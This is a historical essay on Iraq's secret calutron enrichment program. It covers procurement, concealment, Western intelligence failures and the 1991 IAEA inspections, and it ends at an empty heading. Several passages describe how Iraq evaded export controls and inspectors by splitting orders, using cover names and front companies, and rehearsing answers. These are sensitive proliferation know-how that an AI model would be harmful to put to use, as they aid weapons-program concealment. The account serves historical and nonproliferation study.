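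The staff numbers are often repeated but uncertain. Jafar put the total at about 8,000 people at the end of 1990, including those involved only indirectly. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear "scientists and technicians". Because that figure includes technicians, the number of scientists was probably well below 7,000.

Estimates of cost vary even more. In 1991 Albright and Hibbs reported that Iraq had spent as much as $8 billion on calutrons. Albright later put the cost of all the enrichment methods together at more than $1 billion. Davis and Kay estimated $2 billion to $3 billion for Tarmiya alone, but the seized document lists about $110 million for the main construction contract and another $55 million set aside for the chemical buildings and the power station. Those sums exclude the 90 separators Iraq planned to install there, which at an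 assumed $5 million each would add $450 million and bring the total to about $615 million. Research, factories and wages would raise the cost further, but the early estimates for the plant look too high.

Even by the lower figures, the secret program was very large. Thousands of people worked on it, and it needed industrial quantities of steel, copper, pumps and electrical equipment.

### Buying without showing the purpose

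*Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (O'Neill, 2001) draws on interviews with Hamza to describe how Iraq collected technical literature while hiding its purpose. Staff compiled lists of reports from the IAEA's database and from scientific indexes. They avoided ordering many of the reports directly because a long list of requests might have revealed more than a civilian program. "You might get asked questions," Hamza said. Students abroad photocopied papers in university libraries, and agents bought others through front companies in Europe. Hamza also said that a visit to an American national laboratory helped him devise a cover story for buying an accelerator for the calutron work.

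Equipment was harder to explain than documents, but Iraq could buy many of the uncontrolled calutron parts openly if the order looked ordinary. The magnets were the hardest to disguise because each of the main ones at Tarmiya, with its coil, was about 5.5 metres across and weighed more than 50 tons.

Iraq concealed the purpose of the magnets' iron cores by splitting their manufacture. The State Electric Establishment ordered the cores from a European foundry in rough form, with specifications that gave no hint of their use, and two Iraqi plants then machined them to their final shape. The IAEA later obtained both sets of drawings, one from the foundry and one in Iraq. According to an article published by the Middle East Policy Council, a state-owned Austrian firm made many of the magnet poles and sent half of them by truck through Turkey and the rest through Hamburg. The copper for the coils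 came from Finland. The Austrians never asked what the iron was for and had little reason to, since an electricity authority might well need heavy castings.

In 1990 Iraq received four large power supplies from Hipotronics, a company in Brewster, New York. Each could deliver 5 amperes at 45,000 volts, perhaps enough to drive several ion beams in a calutron. Albright and Hibbs report that US Customs approved the export without any review, although it had seized a shipment of vacuum pumps bound for Iraq the year before. The company pointed out that its voltage regulators were not precise enough for calutrons, so Iraq would have needed better ones from elsewhere. The sale shows how lightly the United States checked such equipment, but it does not prove that Iraq used these units in a calutron.

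Iraq obtained know-how for chemical enrichment by pretending to be a customer. Kay, who wrote separately about Iraq's deception methods, described how Iraqi negotiators repeatedly told a French supplier that they needed only a little more data before deciding. After several years they had most of the process, and they then declared it too expensive and began developing it themselves.

The weapons program had a cover name, Petrochemical-3, or PC-3. In an oil-producing country, the name gave a plausible reason for buying pumps, pipes and chemical equipment. Jafar recalled that Iraq sometimes imported equipment through the oil or other industries. From late 1988 almost the whole program belonged to Kamel's Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization, which also managed factories and weapons purchases.

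Iraq hid its secret work at Tuwaitha by controlling what visitors saw and heard. Hamza said staff rehearsed answers to possible questions for days before IAEA inspectors arrived, then led them along fixed paths that kept the secret buildings out of view. An Iraqi physicist had served as an IAEA inspector, so Iraq knew how inspections worked. Iraq did not admit to its laser program until September 1994, well after the war, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*.

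### Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat

A Yugoslav state firm, the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, built Tarmiya to Iraqi design criteria. The site covered about 800,000 square metres. Its main process hall, which inspectors called building 33, measured about 80 by 120 metres and had space for 70 large separators. Buildings on either side held 132 transformers of one megawatt each. A smaller hall with its own transformers was meant for the second stage of enrichment, and most of the other large buildings were for chemical processing.

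Davis and Kay found that electricity reached the site through an underground line from a major substation several kilometres away, and that other buried cables fed the transformer buildings. Albright says Iraq buried the lines to conceal how much electricity the plant used. Heavy air filters in the chemical buildings would have kept uranium particles from escaping.

Tarmiya also lacked the air defences and rings of fencing usual at an important military site. Inspectors later learned that the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, so guards could keep people away from the plant without standing next to it. Kay included the apparent lack of security in his list of Iraqi deceptions, because it made the site look less valuable.

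Iraq had help learning what observers could see. Reiter reports that the KGB taught Iraqi officials to disperse and disguise industrial plants and to hide heat sources. The United States also gave Iraq satellite intelligence during the war with Iran. The Middle East Policy Council article argues that this intelligence showed the Iraqis what American satellites could detect and how to fool them.

Burying the cables hid Tarmiya's connection to the grid, but the transformer buildings stood in the open, and the Yugoslav builders knew the layout even if nobody had told them what the site was for.

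In late 1987 Iraq decided to build a second plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad, using only Iraqi builders. They reused the Tarmiya plans with minor changes. Albright thinks Iraq wanted two plants so that one might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other. The absence of foreign contractors also made the second site more likely to stay secret.

Sources disagree about how alike the plants looked. Kay wrote that Iraq deliberately made buildings with the same plan and purpose look different. He and Davis had earlier described the buildings at Ash Sharqat as identical to those at Tarmiya. If the buildings were identical, copying the plans made the second plant less useful as insurance, because anyone who understood one plant could recognise the other from the air.

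Iraq also lacked the resources to build the backup plant at Ash Sharqat alongside the one at Tarmiya. The first schedule had engineers installing separators alternately at the two sites. In early 1990 managers decided to finish Tarmiya first, because housing was scarce at Ash Sharqat and Tarmiya was already short of trained staff.

### Whether monitoring pushed Iraq towards calutrons

Controls on centrifuge and diffusion technology may have made calutrons, an unwatched route, more attractive to Iraq. Iraqi officials gave this idea some support when they told inspectors that they had dropped diffusion partly because they could not buy what they needed without attracting international attention. The laser group could not obtain copper vapour lasers because of export controls and refusals by suppliers, and some of its staff ended up working on calutrons. PC-3's policy was to avoid foreign help,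 because its leaders believed that the risk of exposure, for instance through a sting operation, outweighed the technical benefits.

The order of events weakens the argument. Iraq put calutrons first in 1981, before its diffusion and laser projects ran into trouble. At that time, its scientists rejected centrifuges as too difficult and ranked diffusion second, even though supplier states had agreed to restrain sales of diffusion systems. Hamza and Iraqi documents trace calutron-related work to the 1970s, and Jafar's training also favored calutrons. The absence of export controls was one advantage among several. In his account of the comparison, Albright mentions that it made buying easy, but he does not say that Iraqi scientists knew foreign analysts had dismissed calutrons.

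Iraq's later behaviour fits the argument even less well. From 1987, despite the risk of detection, Obeidi's group pursued centrifuges, the most closely watched enrichment route, and bought large quantities of controlled equipment with German help.

Part of the explanation may be that Iraq had two organisations that worked differently. Jafar's people built what they could at home and distrusted foreigners. Obeidi's group worked under Kamel, who already had a network for buying weapons abroad and was willing to use it. Export controls could therefore discourage Jafar's group but only inconvenience Obeidi's.

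The Osirak raid had a larger effect than any export list. It destroyed a reactor that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have watched, and France later declined to rebuild it. Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The raid moved Iraq from reactors to enrichment in general, but it does not explain why Iraq preferred calutrons to centrifuges.

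Export controls probably strengthened a choice Iraq had already made for other reasons. The case that they pushed Iraq toward electromagnetic separation would be stronger if Iraq had given up a method it could have mastered in order to avoid notice. Diffusion comes closest, but the engineers working on it had also failed to build a compressor.

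## What Western agencies saw before the war and how they read it

In June 1983, about a year after work on calutrons began at Tuwaitha, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a classified CIA assessment since published by the National Security Archive, reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program". The analysts expected Iraq to use plutonium if it wanted a bomb, and every promising option they listed was a reactor: a rebuilt Osirak, another research reactor, or a larger one for making plutonium or electricity. They thought Iraq could not make bomb material before the 1990s without much more foreign help. Even then, it would have to buy a sizeable reactor abroad.

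Censors removed whole pages before the release, and the remaining text doesn't mention calutrons or centrifuges. It discusses laser enrichment because Iraq was trying to buy lasers and related equipment, but the analysts doubted that lasers would give Iraq bomb material in the foreseeable future.

Analysts followed Iraqi purchases closely. They even recorded an approach to a Swiss firm for one kilogram of very pure calcium, which chemists use to turn uranium or plutonium compounds into metal. They also noticed that Iraq had become more secretive since the Osirak raid. But they doubted that it could hide a large project for long, arguing that a secret reactor would involve too many people and too much material. Iraq signed the main contract for Tarmiya, a project of that size, less than four years after this assessment.

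### Official forecasts

By the end of the 1980s, American agencies assumed that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts wrote in December 1988 that Iraq regarded chemical weapons as a "short-term fix" and nuclear weapons as "the long-term deterrent".

In *Iraqi Military Developments Through 1992*, apparently written in 1989, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, judged that Iraq was unlikely to produce a nuclear device before the mid to late 1990s, because it lacked technical expertise and a ready supply of fissionable material. The released passages do not name an enrichment method. The CIA made a similar forecast in a study, completed in March 1991, of Iraq's weapons programs as they had stood on the eve of the war. It concluded that Iraq could probably have developed nuclear weapons in the late 1990s if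 it had added secretly acquired foreign technology to its own abilities.

That forecast was about right for the centrifuge program. In a postwar paper released decades later, the CIA (2023) judged that the centrifuges would probably have given Iraq a bomb's worth of HEU in the second half of the 1990s. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, an exportcontrols.info case study based on German trial evidence and interviews with Iraqi engineers, likewise estimates that Iraq would have had a working centrifuge plant in the mid-1990s. None of the released forecasts allowed for the calutron program, which had its own buildings and schedule.

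### Estimates during the Kuwait crisis

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, public estimates of the time it needed for a bomb ranged from a few months to ten years. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about the source of the uranium. People who estimated months usually assumed that Iraq would seize the highly enriched uranium already in its safeguarded reactor fuel, while those who estimated years were asking when it could enrich enough uranium by itself.

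Hawkins (1993), in *Déjà Vu All Over Again*, described the official view from inside Los Alamos. He recalled that before American troops landed in Saudi Arabia, the intelligence agencies had agreed that Iraq was several months to a year away from a weapon. They relied heavily on Los Alamos and Livermore, the two US weapons laboratories. Hawkins added that Iraq probably lacked the material for a bomb unless it diverted reactor fuel, so the short estimate probably referred to building the device rather than enriching the uranium. He admitted a "dearth of information" and credited the assessment more to good fortune than to good intelligence.

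On 22 November, President Bush told troops in Saudi Arabia that anyone who measured Saddam's timetable in years might be "seriously underestimating" the threat. Two days later, his national security adviser and defense secretary said there was no new evidence. The president had relied on a worst case in which Iraq hurriedly made a bomb from the safeguarded fuel. In *Hyping the Iraqi Bomb* (1991), Albright and Hibbs pointed out that a poll published two days before the speech had found that a majority supported a war to keep Iraq from getting the bomb, but not one to protect oil supplies. They put credible estimates for an Iraqi bomb at five to ten years, about the same as before the invasion.

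The worst-case scenario was closer to the truth than its critics knew, because after invading Kuwait Iraq had started a crash program to use its reactor fuel in a weapon. But the officials who described the scenario had no evidence of that program and had only worked out what Iraq could do in theory.

Newspapers and broadcasters added incorrect claims. The columnist William Safire wrote that Iraq was enriching uranium with 26 centrifuges. American officials who followed the program told Albright and Hibbs that they had seen no intelligence showing even one working machine. According to *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a set of press summaries from the nonproliferation research centre CNS, the trade journal Nucleonics Week later traced the number to a 1990 Israeli military intelligence report that Iraq had made 26 outer casings for centrifuges. CBS described a site in northern Iraq as a uranium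 mine that would supply a bomb, although Iraq already had hundreds of tonnes of uranium concentrate. In December, the London Sunday Times reported that Iraq was mass-producing centrifuges and had built a cascade at Tuwaitha.

Experts rejected these stories one after another. When Polish workers returning from Iraq said that the country was enriching uranium in more than one place, the Polish government investigated and did not find the reports credible. The workers' claim was broadly true, regardless of what they had seen.

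Both camps were arguing about centrifuges. Those who feared an early bomb thought Iraq had them running, and the sceptics replied, correctly, that it did not. But Iraq could have had another method, so the lack of running centrifuges did not prove that it was years away from enriching its own uranium. On 18 January 1991, the CIA, the DIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee. Its chairman, David Boren, came away believing that the government had seriously overestimated Iraq's nuclear capability before the bombing.

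### What Albright and Hibbs believed in March 1991

Albright and Hibbs were among the best-informed outsiders, and they shared the official view. According to CNS's summary, their main article in the March 1991 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called Iraq's program "so primitive" that sanctions might have set it back more than the bombs did. They wrote that Iraq's major goal was to develop centrifuges.

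Western agencies had good evidence of Iraq's centrifuge work, much of it from Germany and Switzerland. Iraq had bought machines for shaping rotor tubes and end caps, ordered special steel parts, and received blueprints for German centrifuges. Two German engineers had seen the work. One, Bruno Stemmler, described a test stand that he thought was suitable only for elementary trials of a rotor. The other, Walter Busse, thought Iraq needed five more years to develop a working centrifuge. An official at Urenco said that going from making some centrifuge parts to making whole centrifuges could take about five years.

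The Israeli military separately reached similar conclusions. In February 1991, it called Iraq's attempt to make centrifuges "apparently unsuccessful". It estimated that Iraq would need up to two years to build a crude device that would scatter fallout without a full nuclear explosion, and five years to build a 5-kiloton bomb. Israel and the United States had stopped sharing nuclear intelligence after the Osirak raid and resumed only in 1990, so for most of the calutron program, neither could easily check the other's assessment of Iraq.

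In January 1991, Jane's Defence Weekly published an analysis of Soviet satellite photographs of a facility beside hydroelectric plants in northern Iraq. An American nuclear specialist who studied drawings made from the pictures suggested that it might be a centrifuge or gaseous diffusion plant. The specialist's published list of possibilities did not include calutrons, even though they use far more electricity than either method and the site seemed to have plenty. Nobody ever confirmed that the site had anything to do with enrichment.

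In September, Albright and Hibbs revised their view in print. They still thought Iraq would have needed about a year to build a crude device, but now believed it might have had a usable arsenal in two or three years. Almost all of the change came from the discovery of the calutrons.

### The target list

The wartime target list gives a rough measure of how much the American agencies knew. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation for Congress, reported that aircraft had severely or moderately damaged three nuclear-related facilities, less than 15 percent of the nuclear facilities that UN inspectors later identified.

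GAO also says the United Nations identified 16 "main facilities". Three out of 16 is 19 percent, so the lower percentage must refer to a list of more than 20 sites that included minor ones. By either count, the planners had missed at least four-fifths of the program's sites.

The military judged that its aircraft had destroyed 16 of the 21 nuclear, biological and chemical targets it assessed, or 76 percent, the highest success rate of any target category. GAO nevertheless concluded that the nuclear program was "virtually intact", because the planners had not known about most of it. The Pentagon said more mildly that the program "did not suffer as serious a setback as was desired", and its *Final Report Overview* conceded that Iraq's weapons facilities had been "underestimated before the war".

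The site count is better evidence of what planners knew than of what the bombs destroyed. It gives a small workshop the same weight as Tarmiya, which had cost Iraq hundreds of millions of dollars. The planners also classified each target by its main activity, so a strike on a factory that did nuclear work might not count toward the nuclear total. Coalition bombs also hit both Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, so "virtually intact" is too strong.

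Poor communication between analysts and planners may explain some of the gap. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found that intelligence analysts often lacked detailed or timely information on Iraq and were excluded from much of the planning. Planners did not ask the right questions, and analysts did not anticipate them. This criticism covers the whole air campaign, including the hunt for mobile missiles, and does not show that anyone had identified the calutron plants but failed to pass the information on. A Pentagon spokesman's statement in July 1991 suggests that officials lacked the information. He said they were learning things about Iraq's nuclear capability that "we didn't know when we did the target planning for the war".

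### Six signals

Western observers came across traces of Iraq's nuclear work before the war. The table lists six of them and what each would mean if Iraq was building centrifuges or if it was building calutrons.

| Signal | If centrifuges | If calutrons | How people read it then | Did it reach intelligence analysts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German machines and experts, 1987–1990 | Strong evidence | No bearing | An early-stage centrifuge program | Yes, in part |
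| Detonator parts, March 1990 | No bearing | No bearing | Proof of interest in a bomb | Yes |
| Large vacuum pumps, 1989 | Possible use | Strong evidence | Probably for centrifuges | Probably |
| Questions about a CERN magnet, 1979 | No obvious use | Strong evidence | Routine, except to one physicist | No sign that it did |
| Buildings at Tarmiya | Far too much power | Good fit | Unclear | Unclear |
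| Particles on freed hostages, December 1990 | Mildly depleted uranium | Strongly depleted uranium | A hint of calutrons, not conclusive | Yes, very late |

#### German machines and experts

Iraq bought half of H+H Metalform, a German machine maker, in 1987. The company specialised in flow-forming machines, which press metal into thin, strong and very precise tubes that can serve as rocket casings or centrifuge rotors. H+H helped Iraq's missile program, and in December 1988 it also signed a 6.3 million mark contract to supply Iraq's centrifuge group with a machine and related equipment. The shipment went by truck through Turkey and arrived at the end of 1989.

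The company's contacts were more valuable than its machines. It hired Busse, a retired expert on making rotors, as a consultant, and he recommended his former colleague Stemmler. In August 1988, Stemmler flew to Baghdad with a bag holding a stack of classified drawings and documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick. They described early Urenco-type centrifuges that were much better than the old American design Iraq had been copying.

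Part of this became public before the war. Der Spiegel reported in December 1989 that Iraq could use German machine tools to make centrifuges, and in 1990 Stemmler talked to journalists and the German authorities. American officials said his description of the test stand matched their own technical intelligence.

But Stemmler was describing what he had seen in 1988, before Iraq had time to use his drawings. He also had an obvious reason to play down how much he had given away. When the German authorities asked where the test stand was, he placed it in south-eastern Baghdad. It was actually at Rashdiya, north of the city. According to exportcontrols.info, his Iraqi hosts had driven him there by a roundabout route. Inspectors learned of Rashdiya only after the war and did not understand its full importance until 1995. Analysts therefore missed the main site of the centrifuge program too, even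 though they were looking for it and had a witness who had been inside.

#### The detonator parts

In March 1990, American and British authorities caught Iraqi agents trying to smuggle capacitors from a California company, CSI Technologies, through Britain. An implosion bomb needs many explosive charges to go off at almost exactly the same moment, and capacitors of this kind store the electricity that fires them. In 1989, scientists from Al Qaqaa, an Iraqi weapons establishment, had attended a symposium in the United States and asked about krytrons, fast switches that can release the stored electricity.

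The sting made headlines, but according to *Hyping the Iraqi Bomb*, it did not lead to a significant reassessment of Iraq's timetable. An official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained that Iraq still lacked too much know-how and technology.

This was reasonable, because a firing circuit is the same whether the uranium comes from centrifuges, calutrons or stolen reactor fuel. But analysts could also have asked where Iraq expected to get its uranium. Iraq may have been working on detonators early, hoping for bomb material in ten years. It may have planned to use its reactor fuel, or expected to have its own enriched uranium much sooner than analysts expected. Iraq's internal plan of 1988 set 1991 as the date for a first device.

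#### The vacuum pumps

In 1989, Iraq tried to buy 27 large diffusion pumps from CVC Products of Rochester, New York. (Diffusion pumps create a high vacuum and are unrelated to gaseous diffusion.) US Customs grew suspicious and seized the shipment. Nucleonics Week reported in June 1991 that the Commerce Department had blocked the sale in 1990, after Customs decided the pumps could be used in Iraq's centrifuge program. The two accounts differ slightly but may describe successive steps in the same case.

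Centrifuges need a vacuum because air around the rotor would slow and heat it. A calutron needs a much larger vacuum because the whole path of the ion beam has to be nearly free of gas. According to Albright and Hibbs, a typical calutron has one or two diffusion pumps with openings 15 to 20 inches across. At that rate, 27 pumps would have equipped between 13 and 27 calutrons. By the summer of 1991, American officials had concluded that the pumps were for calutrons.

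The seizure denied Iraq the pumps even though officials had probably misread their purpose. But if analysts recorded the order as further evidence of centrifuges, it made their assessment less accurate.

#### The magnet at CERN

In 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN and asked about the main magnet of the NA10 experiment, whose apparatus was about 20 metres long and more than 6 metres high. André Gsponer heard about the visit from the colleague who had answered the engineer's questions. Gsponer had spent the previous year reading about military uses of accelerator technology, and he thought of calutrons almost at once.

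According to Erkman and colleagues, Gsponer then left CERN and in 1980 became the first director of a peace research institute in Geneva. He wrote a paper for that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in the city, warning that technical progress had made electromagnetic separation a serious proliferation risk. He mentioned Iraq specifically. He then tried without success to interest other disarmament specialists. After experts warned him that such disclosures could be dangerous for him and his former colleagues, he stopped speaking publicly about Iraq and calutrons. In 1987 he left Switzerland and went back to theoretical physics.

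Gsponer told this story in detail only after 1991, when he was already known to have been right. His 1980 paper is the strongest part of his account because he wrote it before Iraq officially turned to enrichment. He has also said that Western intelligence agencies "must have known" about Iraq's interest in calutrons, but this is a guess based on his belief that a few physicists could not have been the only people to notice. Nothing in his account shows that an intelligence agency received his warning.

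The two physicists at CERN heard about the same questions but drew opposite conclusions, because Gsponer had already been thinking about how a government might use such a magnet. He had understood the purpose of the visit, although Iraq eventually chose another magnet design for its calutrons.

#### The buildings at Tarmiya

It is unclear what analysts thought Tarmiya was before the war, and the released forecasts do not name the site. Analysts knew that Iraq wanted a centrifuge plant and a missile factory, so either would have been a natural guess, but Tarmiya had far more electricity than a centrifuge plant needs. The main hall alone had more than 100 megawatts available, while a centrifuge plant making about one bomb's worth of HEU a year would draw 50 to 100 kilowatts.

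In June 1991, Nucleonics Week reported that American satellite pictures of Tarmiya from several months earlier might show calutron equipment, but it did not say whether they were taken before the bombing. An analyst could not have read the capacity of the transformers directly from a photograph, but could have estimated it roughly from their number and size. Even a very rough estimate would have distinguished a load of kilowatts from one of 100 megawatts.

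#### Particles on the hostages

Iraq held Westerners near important sites, including nuclear ones, to deter attacks, and released them in December 1990. American specialists then collected particles from some of the freed hostages. One official told Albright and Hibbs that the particles gave evidence of calutron activity. That evidence may have been the US government's first hint of the program.

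This evidence was much more specific than a pump or a machine tool. Calutrons produce very strongly depleted uranium particles, which could hardly have come from centrifuges because a centrifuge plant usually leaves about a third of the uranium-235 in its waste. Officials would not say whether they had found such particles.

They did not consider the result conclusive until the defector provided more direct information in 1991. The account depends on one unnamed official who spoke after the discovery, when there was an incentive to claim an early clue. If it is accurate, analysts had at most a few weeks to act on the particle evidence before the bombing began on 17 January.

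### What never reached the analysts

Some of the best evidence of calutrons stayed with people who weren't hiding it but had no reason to report it, and no rule required them to tell an intelligence agency. The CERN staff answered a visitor's questions about a published design. The European foundry that cast the magnets' iron cores thought it was supplying an electricity authority. The American high-voltage power supplies left the country without a review. According to CNS, their stated purpose was induction welding, an ordinary industrial process.

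These cases belong in a history of the missed program, but they do not show that analysts misread the evidence, because only signals that reached analysts could show that. The detonator parts and the German purchases did reach them, but neither could show whether a country had calutrons. Only the pumps, the particles and any early photographs of Tarmiya could, and the particles came at the very end.

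### How expectation affects a clue

How much a clue like the particles should change an analyst's mind depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the clue is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. No analyst is known to have assigned a numerical probability to Iraq having calutrons, so the figures here are only illustrative.

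Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2 percent chance that Iraq is building calutrons. The odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. The analyst then sees a clue that is ten times as likely if Iraq is building them as if it is not. This multiplies the odds by ten, to about 0.2, which is a probability of 17 percent. For a colleague who started at 20 percent, the same clue raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of 71 percent.

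After seeing the same clue, the first analyst still thinks calutrons are unlikely, while the colleague thinks Iraq probably has them. Both have reasoned correctly. An analyst at 17 percent would naturally call the evidence "not conclusive", as officials apparently did with the particles. The energy analyst Amory Lovins wrote in RMI's 1991 commentary *Lessons from Iraq* that the US government had assumed Saddam would not use calutrons because they were old and inefficient. If that is right, many analysts may have started closer to 2 percent than to 20.

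The arithmetic does not prove that 2 percent was a mistake, and a higher starting figure has drawbacks. In the autumn of 1990, an analyst who thought secret enrichment plants more likely would also have given more credit to the stories about 26 centrifuges and a cascade at Tuwaitha. But even a 17 percent chance of an undetected bomb program would have justified some easy checks, such as searching existing photographs for large substations beside windowless halls.

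If a second clue is independent of the first and just as strong, the analyst who began at 2 percent reaches 67 percent, but only if one person sees both clues. Customs officers had stopped the pumps, intelligence officials had the particles, and Gsponer's paper had gone to a disarmament meeting in Geneva ten years earlier.

The evidence of centrifuges could also mislead analysts who treated the two methods as alternatives. Suppose an analyst assumed that Iraq had chosen only one method, and gave calutrons a 20 percent chance and centrifuges 80 percent. A purchase that was ten times as likely if Iraq had chosen centrifuges would cut the chance of calutrons to about 2 percent. But Iraq could afford both methods and was pursuing both. The rotor machines from H+H were excellent evidence of a centrifuge program, but they should have barely changed the estimate for calutrons.

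## How the program was found and how far it had got

Early in the air war, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out of it, as Davis and Kay recount. This convinced American planners that the site was important. They ordered large raids on it, and on Ash Sharqat because the buildings there were identical.

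The planners had now found both of Iraq's calutron plants but did not know that either plant used calutrons. Analysts could tell from the clearance that Tarmiya held something valuable, but they still thought it might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory.

### The first inspection

The ceasefire resolution of 3 April gave Iraq 15 days to declare its weapons material and the plants that could make it. On 18 April Iraq replied that it had none. After the IAEA objected, Iraq sent a second declaration on 27 April, listing 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al-Qaim. Iraq omitted both calutron plants, the factories that made their feed material, the centrifuge sites and the weapons laboratories, according to the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), a consolidated account of the inspections.

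A team of 34 people from 20 countries, led by Demetrius Perricos of the IAEA, inspected from 15 to 21 May. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) describes what they found at Tuwaitha. Bombs had wrecked most of the important buildings, and Iraqi crews had then cleared them with unusual care. In building 80 they had torn out a heavy reinforced concrete floor. The only equipment left was two magnets, abandoned on a heap of rubble.

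Iraqi officials said that building 80 was for plasma and ion source research, magnet production and a future cyclotron. This nearly described calutron research, but the first team apparently did not draw that conclusion. The inspectors did notice that the building had a 7.4-megawatt power supply and more cooling than its declared uses required.

The team went to Tarmiya on 20 May. Its hosts said that the main building, building 33, made electrical transformers, but the building had no provision for the metal-shaping and coil-winding machines that a transformer factory needs. It did have more than 100 megawatts of power and a supply of purified, chilled water. The team ruled out centrifuges and missiles, but according to Thorne it left Iraq with more questions about the suspect sites than it had when it arrived.

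The first inspection therefore ruled out the explanation national agencies had supplied but did not provide another. It also produced photographs of Tarmiya, which became much more useful a few weeks later.

### The defector and the discs

While the first team was still in Iraq, a young Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country. He had trained abroad and gone home in May 1990 to try to get his family out, but the authorities forced him to work in the nuclear program. Albright and Hibbs report that he gave American officials their first account of the calutron effort. He knew many of the sites, though he was not a calutron specialist.

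At about the same time, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs just outside Tuwaitha and taking them away. The digging had begun almost as soon as the inspectors left. Observers counted more than 20 discs on trucks and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxed equipment under tarpaulins.

Photographs alone would not have shown what the large iron discs were for, because such discs could belong to many kinds of machine. Analysts could recognise them as possible magnet poles because the engineer had described an electromagnetic program. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron plant then studied the photographs that the first team had taken at Tarmiya in May. They knew what a calutron building looked like, and they examined the halls, cranes and power supplies with calutrons in mind.

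The published accounts do not give exact dates for the engineer's testimony or the photographs, so it is hard to say which came first. Each made the other more convincing. The inspections also helped, because Iraq was moving the discs to keep them away from inspectors, which made them much easier to photograph than if they had stayed in a hall.

### Abu Ghraib and Fallujah

The second team had 18 members and worked from 22 June to 3 July, first under Maurizio Zifferero and then under Kay. Its main task was to track down the discs. On 23 June it went to a military camp at Abu Ghraib, where the equipment was known to have gone. Iraqi officers refused to let the inspectors in, but the inspectors photographed boxes through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up inside. Iraq refused access again on 25 June. When it opened the camp on 26 June, the camp was empty.

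On 24 June, during the stand-off, the inspectors returned to Tarmiya and also visited Al Hamath, a pair of tall buildings next to Tuwaitha. Their military escort called the site a truck repair shop, and Iraqi officials later said it was a machine shop. The war had not damaged either building, yet crews had stripped both to the walls and removed parts of the concrete floor. One of the overhead cranes was strongly magnetised, and the team agreed that Iraq had tested magnets there.

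The inspectors had given at least six hours' notice of every earlier visit. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at a military transport compound at Fallujah. The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two other inspectors drove about 30 kilometres around the compound to intercept it.

They found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, by Thorne's count. The crews had left in such a hurry that many loads were only partly covered. Iraqi security men fired shots and searched the inspectors, but the inspectors kept their film. When the team later asked to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one, with none of the equipment in the photographs, and gave them two days to examine it.

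A high-level mission went to Baghdad to protest the three incidents. It reported to the UN that Iraq had cooperated satisfactorily with three other disarmament teams in the country. Iraq was obstructing the nuclear team in particular, which suggested that it most wanted to hide its nuclear work.

By the end of the second inspection, before Iraq had admitted anything, the IAEA team had concluded that Iraq had an undeclared electromagnetic enrichment program. Intelligence had led the inspectors to the program. A defector had named the method, and satellites had tracked the equipment from one hiding place to the next. The inspectors proved that the tip was right, which neither the defector's account nor satellite images could have done alone, and over the following months they measured what Iraq had built.

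### The declaration of 7 July

Iraq's declaration of 7 July was about 30 pages long and covered calutrons, centrifuges and chemical enrichment. Iraq insisted that all the work was civilian. The declaration omitted gaseous diffusion, which Iraqi officials disclosed to the third inspection team at about the same time. The head of the Iraqi inspection team confirmed, in correspondence circulated by the UN (1991), that the calutron equipment had stood at Tarmiya and in building 80. On 18 July, the IAEA's Board of Governors condemned Iraq for violating its safeguards agreement.

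The third team spent most of its visit, from 7 to 18 July, checking the declaration. Most of the equipment was buried at sites scattered across the desert. Iraqi crews had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the iron was too thick.

At Tarmiya, inspectors checked how many separators Iraq had installed. In the main hall, the Iraqis had poured concrete over an essential part of the calutron installation. Al-Anbari (1991), in *Lettre datée du 7 août 1991, adressée au Secrétaire général*, a list of corrections from Iraq's ambassador to the UN, stated that Iraqi officials had themselves pointed to the slab as proof of the number. The inspectors had the slab removed. According to Al-Anbari, they confirmed that eight separators had worked in the first row and that another 17, which had never run, were being installed in the second.

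The count came from Iraq, which had a stake in it, so an independent check was valuable. In July and August, the fourth inspection team visited the factories that had made the separator parts. It told the UN that the rate at which the factories could produce parts matched the quantities Iraq had declared. A large hidden set of calutrons would have needed more factory capacity than the inspectors found.

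### Soil samples and swipes

Inspectors also took soil samples and surface wipes at the suspect sites, hoping to find the strongly depleted uranium that calutrons leave behind. These samples played only a minor part in the discovery. Laboratories were still analysing them when the IAEA reported its conclusion on 11 July, and the agency warned that bombing and clearance might make some results inconclusive.

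In its report on the October inspection, the IAEA described samples containing uranium enriched to 93 percent, which had probably not come from Iraq's own enrichment program. Iraqi officials denied having acquired or produced any such uranium, and repeated the denial in November (IAEA, 1991). Contamination from Iraq's French reactor fuel, which had the same enrichment, is a possible explanation, but it fits poorly with their denial of having acquired such uranium. The particles from the hostages had raised a similar problem the winter before, because a trace showed that someone had handled a kind of uranium, but not where, when or in what quantity.

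### The documents of September

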